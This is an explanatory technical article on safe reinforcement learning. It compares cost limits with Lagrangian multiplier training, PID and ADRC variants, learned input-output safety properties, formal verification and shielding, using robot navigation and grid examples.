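# Safety costs and learned safety properties in reinforcement learning

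## How safety is described to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer writes a function that scores outcomes, and the agent learns from those scores how to act. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid doing damage, sometimes even while it is still learning. Most researchers in the area describe damage with a second number, the cost, which rises each time the agent does something unsafe, and they train the agent to keep its average cost under a limit. A rival approach describes safety as a set of rules about what the agent must not do in particular situations. Its proponents have found ways to collect these rules during training from the agent's accidents.

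### States, actions and rewards

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained a small simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal without a map in a cluttered arena four metres square. At each step the robot receives eleven laser distance readings and the distance and direction of the goal. These thirteen numbers are the state, or as much of it as the robot can observe. The robot then chooses an action from a short list of movements, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The reward is 1 if the robot has reached the goal. Otherwise it is the reduction in the robot's distance from the goal since the previous step, minus a small constant that favours short paths. A run, also called an episode, lasts at most 500 steps.

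The policy is the rule that picks an action from what the agent observes. Here it is a neural network with one output per action. During training the policy chooses partly at random so that the robot tries different actions; in testing the robot can take the action with the highest output. Training maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards over a run. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

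Most of the experiments that bear on the dispute between costs and rules train the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between gathering experience with the current policy and adjusting the network on it, so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. Its distinctive feature is that once an action's probability has moved in the favoured direction by a set fraction, say 20 per cent, moving it further does not improve the training objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82, while the same objective without it averaged −0.39. PPO has no safety mechanism of its own, so the designer has to introduce safety through the training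 signals.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of the loop above: states, actions, rewards, a discount factor, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c and a cost limit d. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it the de facto standard for constrained reinforcement learning. The task is to find the policy π that solves

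$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

Here s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and the expectation is an average over the runs that the policy produces. A person chooses d. Training usually handles the constraint with the Lagrangian method, which multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight, called the multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. A limit on expected total cost is only one way to write a safety constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven.

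Discounting makes the same unsafe event count for less the later it happens. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 200 adds about 0.13 to the sum, while the same collision at the start adds 1. This problem does not arise in the experiments of Ray and colleagues, because they sum the costs of a finite run without a discount. Their d is therefore the maximum average number of unsafe steps per run that the policy is allowed.

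That reading also depends on the cost being an indicator, which is 1 on a step that counts as unsafe and 0 on every other step. All the benchmark environments in Safety Gym, the test suite Ray and colleagues released, use indicator costs. Each step with a cost of 1, such as a step with a collision, is an unsafe event.

Researchers use so crude a signal because a graded cost needs a figure for the risk in every state, and Marchesini and colleagues point out that such figures are as hard to design as rewards. The added risk of being ten centimetres from an obstacle rather than twenty, for example, depends on the robot's speed and heading, and on what the obstacle is. Contact is much easier to detect. But the indicator discards information about how severe a collision was or how narrowly the robot avoided one. A light brush and a full-speed crash both incur a cost of 1, while a miss incurs a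 cost of 0 whether it is by a centimetre or a metre. Marchesini and colleagues argue that the agent therefore has to visit many unsafe states before it learns where the danger is.

The meaning of the limit d also depends on whether a collision ends the run. If it does, the undiscounted total cost cannot exceed 1, and its expectation is the probability of colliding. If the run continues, the total can keep rising. In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) used obstacles that do not end the run, and set the limit for their constrained method at 5 with fixed obstacles and 12 with moving ones. A policy can meet a limit of 12 and still collide in every run. They took these values from the average cost of the competing methods to keep the comparison fair, and a designer could set a lower limit.

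### Three meanings of "safety"

The field has no settled definition of "safe". *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five, including never entering a state that a human has labelled unsafe and always being able to return to any state already visited. Much of the disagreement over whether to describe safety with costs or rules comes from a different ambiguity about what kind of object the word "safe" applies to.

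A limit on expected cost applies to an average over runs, so no single run can violate it. Suppose the limit d is one collision per run. A policy that has no collisions in 99 of every 100 runs and 100 collisions in the remaining run meets the limit exactly.

Formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs correct, has an older meaning that applies to single histories. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided what one has to prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must. One of his examples was a process that must never put a message into a full buffer. In a later account, *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), he dates the rigorous definition of safety to his own work of 1984 and that of liveness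 to Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. Alpern and Schneider treat a property as a set of allowed histories, each an infinite sequence of states. A property P is a safety property if every history outside P has gone wrong by some finite point, after which no continuation can repair it. In the notation that Tripakis (2019) uses in *Safety and Liveness*, with P for the set of allowed histories:

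$$\forall \sigma\notin P\ \ \exists k\ \ \forall\rho:\quad \sigma[1..k]\cdot\rho\ \notin P,$$

where σ is a history, σ[1..k] its first k states and ρ any continuation.

"The robot never touches an obstacle" fits this definition because nothing the robot does after a collision can undo it. "The robot eventually reaches the goal" does not fit, because a robot that hasn't reached the goal yet might still do so. Adding a deadline of 500 steps makes this requirement a safety property, since a robot that misses the deadline can't meet it later. A requirement can therefore be a safety property in the formal sense without having anything to do with harm.

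The researchers who work on learned rules use "safety property" more narrowly, for an input-output rule on the policy network. Marchesini and colleagues define it as a region of inputs paired with a condition on the output. In words: with an obstacle close ahead, do not drive forward. The region contains every set of sensor readings that counts as "an obstacle close ahead", and the condition is that the network must not choose the forward action for any of them. (Their formula requires the forward output to be lower than every other output, which is stricter than not choosing it. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ask only that some other output be higher.)

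For the same navigation task, the 2026 survey also describes a requirement that no run starting from a given set of states ever reaches a collision. This requirement applies to whole runs and is a safety property in Lamport's sense. Checking it requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, while checking the input-output rule requires only the network. From here on, "safety property" means the input-output rule unless stated otherwise.

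### One collision in each description

Suppose that at step 200 the robot's front sensor detects an obstacle a few centimetres away, the goal is directly behind it, and the policy chooses to move forward. The robot hits the obstacle.

In the CMDP, the collision is recorded as a cost of 1 at step 200. Adding up these costs over many runs shows how often the policy collides, which neither of the other descriptions does. The cost doesn't record the sensor readings or the robot's speed, and the earlier steps have a cost of 0, even if the last ten led straight at the obstacle. If cutting through obstacles earns enough reward, the best policy under the constraint will include some collisions, as long as their average stays within d.

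If safety is described as a formal property, the same collision violates it at step 200, and the run remains in violation whatever happens afterwards. A run with one collision violates the property just as much as a run with forty. The property doesn't capture how frequent or severe the collisions are, or which earlier decision made the crash hard to avoid. It covers collisions from any cause, including a moving obstacle rolling into a stationary robot.

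The input-output rule forbids an action, such as driving forward, when the robot has certain sensor readings, and it doesn't mention collisions. A policy that drives forward on those readings breaks the rule even if the obstacle moves away in time and nobody gets hurt. If an obstacle hits the robot from behind while it is standing still, the policy hasn't broken the rule. The advantage is that the rule also covers readings the robot has never had, and a researcher can test the network on them without driving the robot. Such a test doesn't show whether the robot will ever encounter those readings, or where its permitted turns will take it a few seconds later. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues notes more generally that a policy can behave robustly at each step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors compound over a long run.

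### Soft and hard constraints

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety requirements by strength. A hard constraint holds at every step. A probabilistic constraint holds at each step with at least a stated probability. A soft constraint only encourages compliance, either by penalising breaches or by limiting the expected total safety cost over a run, so the CMDP's limit belongs to the weakest level. Under a probabilistic constraint, the chance of at least one breach can become large over a long run. If each step is safe with probability 99.9 per cent, and the steps are independent, a run of 500 steps has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one breach.

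The appropriate level of safety depends on how much harm a single violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where one violation is catastrophic, as with collisions in autonomous driving or voltage limits in power systems. Hard constraints need accurate models and tend to make the system overcautious. Soft constraints suit exploration in simulation, requirements that express a preference, and violations the system can recover from, such as briefly going too fast. The review recommends combining the two, with soft penalties during training and a hard filter on actions during operation.

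A safety property can act as a hard or a soft constraint. As a statement about a network, the rule is hard, because a single input in the region that produces "forward" breaks it. The 2023 training method of Marzari and colleagues treats the rule as soft. It estimates the share of inputs in the region that break the rule and subtracts that share from the reward as a penalty. Training on a property therefore does not guarantee that the finished network obeys it.

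Formal verification either proves that a network obeys a safety property for every input in a given region or produces an input that breaks it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a solver that does this and tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case solving time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Because verification is too slow to repeat throughout training, Marzari and colleagues sample inputs during training and verify the network afterwards.

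### Who holds which view

Ray and colleagues at OpenAI are the clearest advocates of soft costs. They proposed that research on safe exploration should, as standard, put task performance in the reward and safety in a separate cost with a limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) argues for a shield, a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, and acknowledges that someone must first supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. The main advocates of learned properties are Marchesini, Marzari and Farinelli, who worked at the University of Verona and Northeastern University. They began with rules written largely by hand from facts such as the robot's size and speed, then moved on to rules that the training process collects from collisions. Other researchers agree that a signal of 0 or 1 carries too little information but would rather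 improve the cost than replace it, for instance by making it rise before the robot makes contact.

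## The case for soft costs: Lagrangian training

### A limit instead of a penalty

A designer who wants a robot to avoid collisions could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each one, but Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate before training what collision rate a given penalty will produce. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to collide, and if it is too large, the agent may not learn the task at all. With a cost limit, the designer instead specifies the acceptable outcome, such as "at most 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000", and the training algorithm searches for the penalty that achieves it.

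Ray and colleagues see two other advantages in keeping cost separate from reward. First, most safety requirements have a level beyond which reducing cost further makes no useful difference, and a limit can express that level while a weighted sum of reward and cost cannot. Second, they conjecture, but did not test, that a cost may carry over from one task to another. "Do not strike a person" applies to a robot whatever it is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another.

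Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that designers can get a cost wrong as easily as a reward, so a constraint only moves the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs as well. Constrained reinforcement learning is therefore compatible with learning from human judgements, but the learned cost can still be wrong.

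The method also needs no model of the world. The agent learns from a cost it receives after each step, so nobody has to write down how the robot and its surroundings move, or list the unsafe actions in advance as a shield requires. But the agent has to collide with things to learn about collisions. The announcement that accompanied the test suite, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), raised the possibility of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. In the paper itself, Ray and colleagues wrote more cautiously that standard methods that use neither a model nor stored experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

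### One round of training

Write J_r(π) and J_c(π) for the expected total reward and cost of a policy π. The Lagrangian combines them with the cost limit d and a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training searches for the policy that maximizes L when the multiplier is chosen to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising the multiplier can make L arbitrarily low, so a policy can keep L high for every multiplier only if it stays within the limit.

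For any fixed multiplier λ, the term λd is constant and does not affect which policy is best, so the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason that limits on expected cost are popular, since rewards and costs add up in the same way if they use the same discount factor, and existing algorithms therefore work almost unchanged.

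A round of training begins with the current policy acting in the environment for a batch of runs. The algorithm records rewards and costs and averages the total cost per run. It then adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda+K\,(\hat J_c-d)\big),$$

where Ĵ_c is the measured average cost and K a step size that the designer chooses. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 60 and a step size of 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.01 × 35 = 0.35. If a later batch has an average cost of 15, it falls by 0.10.

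The policy update depends on how good each recorded action was. Two more neural networks estimate the future reward and the future cost from a given state, and the one that estimates cost is called the cost critic. The algorithm uses these estimates to compute the reward advantage A_r of an action, which is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average choice in that state, and the cost advantage A_c, the same comparison for cost. PPO then makes an action more likely if A_r − λA_c is positive and less likely if it is negative.

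Suppose that squeezing past an obstacle has a reward advantage of 0.5 because it saves time, and a cost advantage of 1 because it leads on average to one extra unsafe step. The multiplier is the amount of reward subtracted for each expected unsafe step, so at 0.35 the combined advantage is 0.15 and the policy squeezes past more often. If the next batch also has a cost of 60, the multiplier rises to 0.70, the combined advantage falls to −0.20, and the policy starts to avoid squeezing past.

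Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, divide the combined objective by 1 + λ because a large multiplier λ would otherwise produce policy updates large enough to destabilise learning. Reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost has a weight of λ/(1 + λ). Later work has kept this rescaling.

The designer now chooses K instead of guessing a penalty, and the right K depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the multiplier must also be ten times larger to have the same effect. When Stooke and colleagues scaled the rewards by 0.1 and by 10 on a simple Safety Gym task, the course of training changed dramatically. Rescaling the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part made the learning curves nearly identical across reward scales.

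### Safety Gym and constrained policy optimisation

Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs with twelve joints. The three tasks are reaching a series of goals, pressing the correct buttons and pushing a box to a target. The obstacles include forbidden zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins, and their layout changes at random for each run. Each combination of robot and task has two densities of obstacles, which makes 18 environments with constraints. Ray and colleagues used runs of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 unsafe steps, or 2.5 per cent.

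They compared Lagrangian training with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam, one of the three authors, had introduced with other colleagues in 2017. At each update, CPO solves a small constrained problem to find the policy change that most improves predicted reward while keeping predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. This calculation also sets the penalty on cost, so CPO doesn't carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. In theory, this keeps the policy close to the limit throughout training, and CPO had done better than Lagrangian training in the 2017 experiments.

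The result on Safety Gym was the opposite. The averages below cover all 18 environments. Ray and colleagues scaled them so that unconstrained PPO scores 1 both for reward and for the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is a predecessor of PPO that also restricts how far one update can move the policy.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
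| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |

CPO earned most of the unconstrained reward because it removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to approximation errors in CPO's calculation, and infer that the new environments are harder than those in the original 2017 experiments. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original experiments had used to shape the cost. They trained each method three times per environment with hand-tuned settings, and warn against treating any score as the best a method can achieve.

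The Lagrangian methods stayed within the cost limit but lost a lot of reward, and the size of the loss depended on the robot. TRPO with a multiplier scored 0.57 on reward with Point but only 0.05 with Doggo, where PPO with a multiplier scored 0.00. Without a constraint, Doggo learned to walk and do its tasks with both algorithms. A robot that hardly makes progress can easily meet a cost limit, so the low costs in the Doggo environments are weak evidence of safe behaviour. Even so, PPO with a multiplier became a standard constrained baseline, including in the navigation tests of learned safety properties.

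### Why the cost oscillates

The multiplier depends on the sum of past differences between cost and limit, so it lags behind the policy. If the measured cost falls from 60 to 50, 40, 30 and then 25, with the same limit of 25 and step size of 0.01, a multiplier that starts at zero rises to 0.35, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.80, and stays at 0.80 when the cost reaches the limit. The multiplier is therefore at its highest when the policy has become safe enough. The cost keeps falling, and if it settles at 15, the multiplier needs eight more updates to return to zero. During that time the robot is more cautious than the limit requires and loses reward. Once the multiplier is low, risking collisions again earns the robot more reward than the penalty takes away, and the cost climbs back over the limit.

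Control engineers call a rule of this sort integral control, because its output follows the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues found oscillations, or an overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most Safety Gym environments. In a clear case the multiplier's wave ran a quarter of a cycle behind the cost's, which is characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller. They build on an analysis from 1988 by Platt and Barr, who treated constrained optimisation as continuous motion. If x stands for the parameters of the policy and g(x) for the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, the motion obeys

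$$\ddot x+A\,\dot x+K\,g(x)\,\nabla g(x)=0.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the parameters back towards the limit. The matrix A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, acts as friction. With little friction, the weight swings back and forth.

A larger step size K shortens the swings and can remove them, but in the experiments it also reduced the reward. With K at 0.1 on one Doggo task, the weight on cost jumped between its extremes from one round to the next, so in many rounds the policy learned almost nothing about the task.

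### PID and ADRC

Stooke and colleagues replaced the multiplier update with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which is among the most widely used methods in engineering. The multiplier becomes a sum of three terms, cut off at zero:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here Δ is the present cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. Using only the running total gives the traditional method. The proportional term responds at once. With K_P and K_I both at 0.01, a first measured cost of 60 raises the multiplier to 0.70, compared with 0.35 from the running total alone. As soon as the cost drops below the limit, the proportional term turns negative and reduces the penalty. In the spring equation, this term can only add friction. The derivative term responds to a rising cost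 even before the cost reaches the limit.

In tests on four Safety Gym tasks, adding the proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training for every integral step size below 0.1. On the Doggo task with the densest obstacles around its goals, adding this term achieved combinations of high reward and low excess cost that the traditional method did not reach at any setting. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on another Doggo task.

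Other researchers have had less success with PID. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different way to keep costs down, reports no significant difference between PID and the ordinary multiplier on TRPO, even after considerable tuning. In its task of driving a car to a goal, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the costliest 1 per cent of runs had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without. PID has three gains to set, and settings that work in one environment may not work in another.

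Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, published in January 2026, tried to remove that sensitivity with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Their method makes two changes. It first replaces the fixed limit with a moving target r(t) that begins at the current cost and slides down to the limit. If the cost is not changing at the start, the target is

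$$r(t)=d+(J_0-d)(1+ct)\,e^{-ct},$$

where J₀ is the starting cost and c sets the speed. From a cost of 60 towards a limit of 25, with c at 0.1 and one unit of time per update, the target is about 51 after ten updates and 26 after fifty. The multiplier no longer starts with an error of 35 to accumulate. The method accepts costs above the limit early in training in order to avoid an overshoot later.

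The other change is an estimator of everything that affects the cost besides the multiplier, such as the policy's learning and measurement noise. It compares the observed change in cost with the change expected from the multiplier alone, and the multiplier update offsets the difference. Zhang and colleagues prove that ordinary and PID updates are special cases of their method. They also derive a minimum estimator strength that keeps the process stable, but only for a simplified model of how cost responds to the multiplier.

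They report up to 74 per cent fewer runs over the limit, 89 per cent smaller excesses and 67 per cent lower average cost. These figures match a single comparison with PID, on a task where a racing car drives to a goal, using the best of three values for one of the gains. At the standard setting, averaged over five training runs on the same task, the share of runs over the limit fell from 72 per cent with PID to 47 per cent, and the average cost fell from 49 to 30. This is a substantial improvement, but the average cost over training was still above the limit of 25.

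In the main results for a task where a car pushes a box, the rows for three of the four base algorithms repeat figures that the appendix lists under a different task. The appendix's figures for box-pushing show smaller gains. With TD3, one of the three, the share of runs over the limit falls from 50 to 40 per cent in the appendix, but from 70 to 41 per cent in the main results. The figures for the fourth algorithm, PPO, are the same in both places. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, ADRC cut the average cost with TRPO from 24 to 12 and the reward by a quarter, even though the average cost was already under the cost limit, which was again 25.

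### A separate multiplier for each state

PID and ADRC change how the multiplier moves over time, but they still apply the same penalty in every state. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) argue that a single multiplier makes the robot too cautious where there is no danger and not cautious enough where there is. Their method, ALaM, requires the expected future cost to stay within a limit from every starting state, so it uses a neural network to set a multiplier for each state.

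Earlier multiplier networks oscillated more than single multipliers. A network that raises the penalty beside an obstacle tends to raise it in nearby safe areas too, and when the policy moves elsewhere the network can lose a penalty that it had learned correctly. ALaM adds a second penalty proportional to the square of the excess cost, which acts immediately while the multiplier catches up. It also computes, for each sampled state, the value that the multiplier should take next,

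$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\big(0,\ \lambda(x)+\rho F(x)\big),$$

and trains the network to reproduce these values. Here F(x) is the expected future cost from state x, and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. Earlier methods moved the network's internal weights directly in the direction of the excess cost, which does not change its outputs by the intended amounts.

On eight tasks, ALaM had the best overall combination of reward and cost among eight methods, six of which used the same base algorithm. Oscillations grew when the team restored the older update. Maps of the multiplier around an obstacle showed the penalty zone in front of it widening as the robot's speed increased, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. PID reduced oscillations in these tests but often lost reward. Citing a 2025 comparison by Spoor and colleagues, the team claims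 that PID frequently does no better than the ordinary update.

### A limit of zero

When a person is standing in the robot's path, the natural limit is zero collisions. The Lagrangian method has trouble with this limit because costs are never negative. With the limit d at 0, each update adds K times the measured cost to the multiplier, so the multiplier can rise or stay the same but never fall, even if later runs are safe. For example, at a step size K of 0.01, an average of half an unsafe step per run adds 0.005 per update.

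The theory also loses its usual footing. Most guarantees for Lagrangian training assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit. The condition matters because it bounds the multiplier. Let R* be the best reward possible within the limit and λ* the best multiplier, and suppose some policy earns reward R₀ at a cost of d − C, with C above zero. At λ* no policy has a Lagrangian above R*, and this policy's Lagrangian is R₀ + λ*C. Hence

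$$\lambda^{*}\le\frac{R^{*}-R_0}{C}.$$

If R* is 10 and a robot that stands still earns no reward and incurs no cost, the best multiplier is at most 0.4 with a limit of 25 and at most 10 with a limit of 1. With a limit of zero, no policy can have a cost strictly below the limit, so C is zero and the bound disappears.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a finite multiplier still exists. Such a problem can be written as a linear programme, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The variables are the expected discounted numbers of times that the agent takes each action in each state. Duality for linear programmes guarantees a best multiplier whenever the problem has a solution, even without Slater's condition. There is also a more direct argument. For a fixed multiplier, some deterministic policy is always among the best, and there are only finitely many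 deterministic policies. Each one that ever incurs a cost has a positive expected cost, so a large enough multiplier makes all of them worse than the best policy with no cost. Any larger multiplier also works, so in principle it does no harm that the multiplier cannot come down.

This argument fails when a robot with continuous controls can have policies whose costs are positive but arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a robot might choose how closely to cut a corner, where a choice a between 0 and 1 leads to a collision with probability a and earns a reward of √a. If the collision limit is zero, the best choice is a = 0. But the Lagrangian √a − λa is largest at a = 1/(4λ²), which is above zero for every multiplier λ. The robot collides in 1 per cent of runs at λ = 5 and in 0.01 per cent at λ = 50. The multiplier has to grow without bound, and the collision probability approaches zero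 without reaching it.

The reward and cost in this example are also bounded and continuous, and have the convex shape that ALaM's convergence proof requires. The proof assumes that a best multiplier exists. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit from zero to 0.1 in their experiments to keep the policy from becoming too conservative. With their discount factor of 0.99, this limit allows one step about 230 steps ahead that is certain to be unsafe.

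A multiplier that only rises also makes it hard for a robot to learn its task if it has not already done so. With the scaling by 1/(1 + λ), a multiplier of 49 leaves reward with 2 per cent of the weight in each policy update. Some researchers have nevertheless trained agents with cost limits of zero, and even with negative limits.

### When no fixed multiplier gives the right policy

Even with an ordinary limit and a known best multiplier, the policy that goes with them may be unknown. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a robot that monitors two rooms, R₁ and R₂, connected by a hall, R₀. From the hall it must go to one of the rooms, and from a room it can stay or return to the hall. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each room and otherwise as much time as possible in the hall. The solution is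 to choose each move by tossing a coin, so that the robot spends a third of its time in each place.

If a weighted sum replaces the two requirements, the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step in the hall, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. If both weights are below 1, the robot does best by returning to the hall at every opportunity, so it spends half its time there and too little in the two rooms. If the larger weight is above 1, it does best by staying in the room with that weight. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so all policies tie and the robot has no reason to choose the coin-tossing policy over a bad one.

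The same thing can happen with a cost limit. Suppose a robot can drive fast, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 60 per run, or carefully, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 10. Under a cost limit of 25, it should drive fast in 30 per cent of runs, which is acceptable because the limit applies only to the average. With a multiplier below 0.2, it does best by always driving fast, and above 0.2, by always driving carefully. At exactly 0.2, the two styles tie. This happens because an unconstrained problem always has a best policy without randomness, while a constrained problem may need a random mixture.

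Lagrangian training handles such a problem by switching between two extreme policies. The multiplier rises until the policy changes, then falls until it changes back. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the average over time meets the requirements with probability one and that the reward comes close to the best possible, provided that Slater's condition holds and the policy is the best one for the current multiplier at every stage. This result applies to the whole sequence of policies, so an engineer who stops training and installs the latest network on the robot gets only one of the two extreme policies. Some oscillation is therefore part of the solution in these problems, and a controller that removes it does not by itself produce the right mixture.

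They add the multiplier to the state. During training, the policy receives the sensor readings and a multiplier, and learns the best behaviour for each multiplier it might encounter. Once the robot is operating, the multiplier keeps changing according to how far behind each requirement is, and the policy switches behaviour at once because it has already learned what to do. Ordinary training has to relearn the behaviour each time. In their simulation of the two-room problem, an ordinary method took about 8,000 rounds to change its policy after the multiplier had passed the switching point.

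They also tested the method on a larger problem with four regions, which the agent had to monitor for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the time. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements. The guarantee applies to long-run averages. The method also needs a signal during operation that shows whether each requirement is being met, which the agent in the monitoring problem gets from its own position. A robot with a collision limit would need to keep detecting and counting its collisions after training, and would change its behaviour only after the count changed.

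## The case for blocking unsafe actions: shielding

Lagrangian training changes the policy only after unsafe events have raised the measured cost, whereas a shield checks each action before the agent takes it.

### Forbidding instead of pricing

A multiplier sets how heavily collisions are penalized. Advocates of shields argue that some actions should be blocked instead. If a car must never run a red light, the designer should remove that action from the agent's choices, which avoids having to choose a penalty for it.

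Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, who introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, add that designers often know such requirements before training starts. For a self-driving car, they list staying in the correct lane, stopping at red lights and keeping to the speed limit. The agent does not have to learn these through accidents, so training can focus on what is hard to write down, such as how a particular passenger wants to balance speed against a smooth ride. The guarantee also holds from the first training run, however slowly or badly the agent learns.

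### Solving a game on a six-cell grid

A shield must block actions that would make a later safety violation unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so a shield that only forbade driving the last metre would act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore compute the shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment.

The safety rule is written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. "The robot never enters the pit" becomes G ¬pit. An algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run step by step and moves to an error state once the run breaks the rule. The pit rule needs only one state besides the error state, while "never stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row" needs more because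 the automaton has to count the steps.

The model lists every situation that might follow each action, without probabilities. It can be much coarser than the real environment, but it must include everything the real environment can do.

Take a robot on this grid:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | A | B | C |
| Bottom | D | E | pit |

The robot moves one cell north, south, east or west, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Cell C is a steep slope. Being in C breaks no rule, but whatever the robot does there, it slides into the pit. Cell B is icy, so a robot that heads south from B may reach E or skid into C.

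The algorithm treats the problem as a game. One player picks the robot's action, and the other, the environment, picks the worst result that the model allows. The set W₀ contains every state in which the run has not yet broken the rule. Each round then deletes the states in which every action might lead out of the set:

$$W_{k+1}=\{\,g\in W_k:\ \text{some action } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Post}(g,a)\subseteq W_k\,\},$$

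where Post(g, a) is the set of states that may follow action a in state g.

The starting set W₀ contains cells A to E. The first round removes C, because every action there ends in the pit. The second round rules out moving east from B, which leads to C, and moving south, which might. B stays in the set because the robot can still go west to A, or push north against the wall and stay put. Nothing else changes, so the final set is A, B, D and E, and the robot can stay safe for ever from any of these cells.

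The shield allows exactly the actions whose possible results are all in the final set. It permits only west and north in B, everything except east in E, and everything in A and D. If every move from B could end in C, the second round would delete B, and the shield would also forbid entering B from A or E.

An indicator cost, by contrast, would register only the fall, one step after the last chance to prevent it.

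Alshiekh and colleagues give a larger example, a 100-litre water tank that must never run dry or fill up. Each time the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. While it is open, up to two litres flow in per second, and possibly none flow out. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore add six litres and fill the tank before the controller may close it. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, although that number does not appear in the rule. The game for this problem has 602 states, and a desktop computer produced the shield in less than a second.

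### Before the choice or after it

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice. In cell B, for example, the agent can pick only west or north. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. It also works on a trained policy without changing it.

When the shield replaces an action during training, the training algorithm needs a rule for what to record. Suppose the agent chooses east in B, the shield substitutes west, and the environment returns a reward for going west. The algorithm can penalize the choice of east, so that the agent learns to avoid the slope without ever sliding down it. Or it can credit east with the reward for going west, in which case the agent may come to prefer east, because choosing it has always been followed by good rewards.

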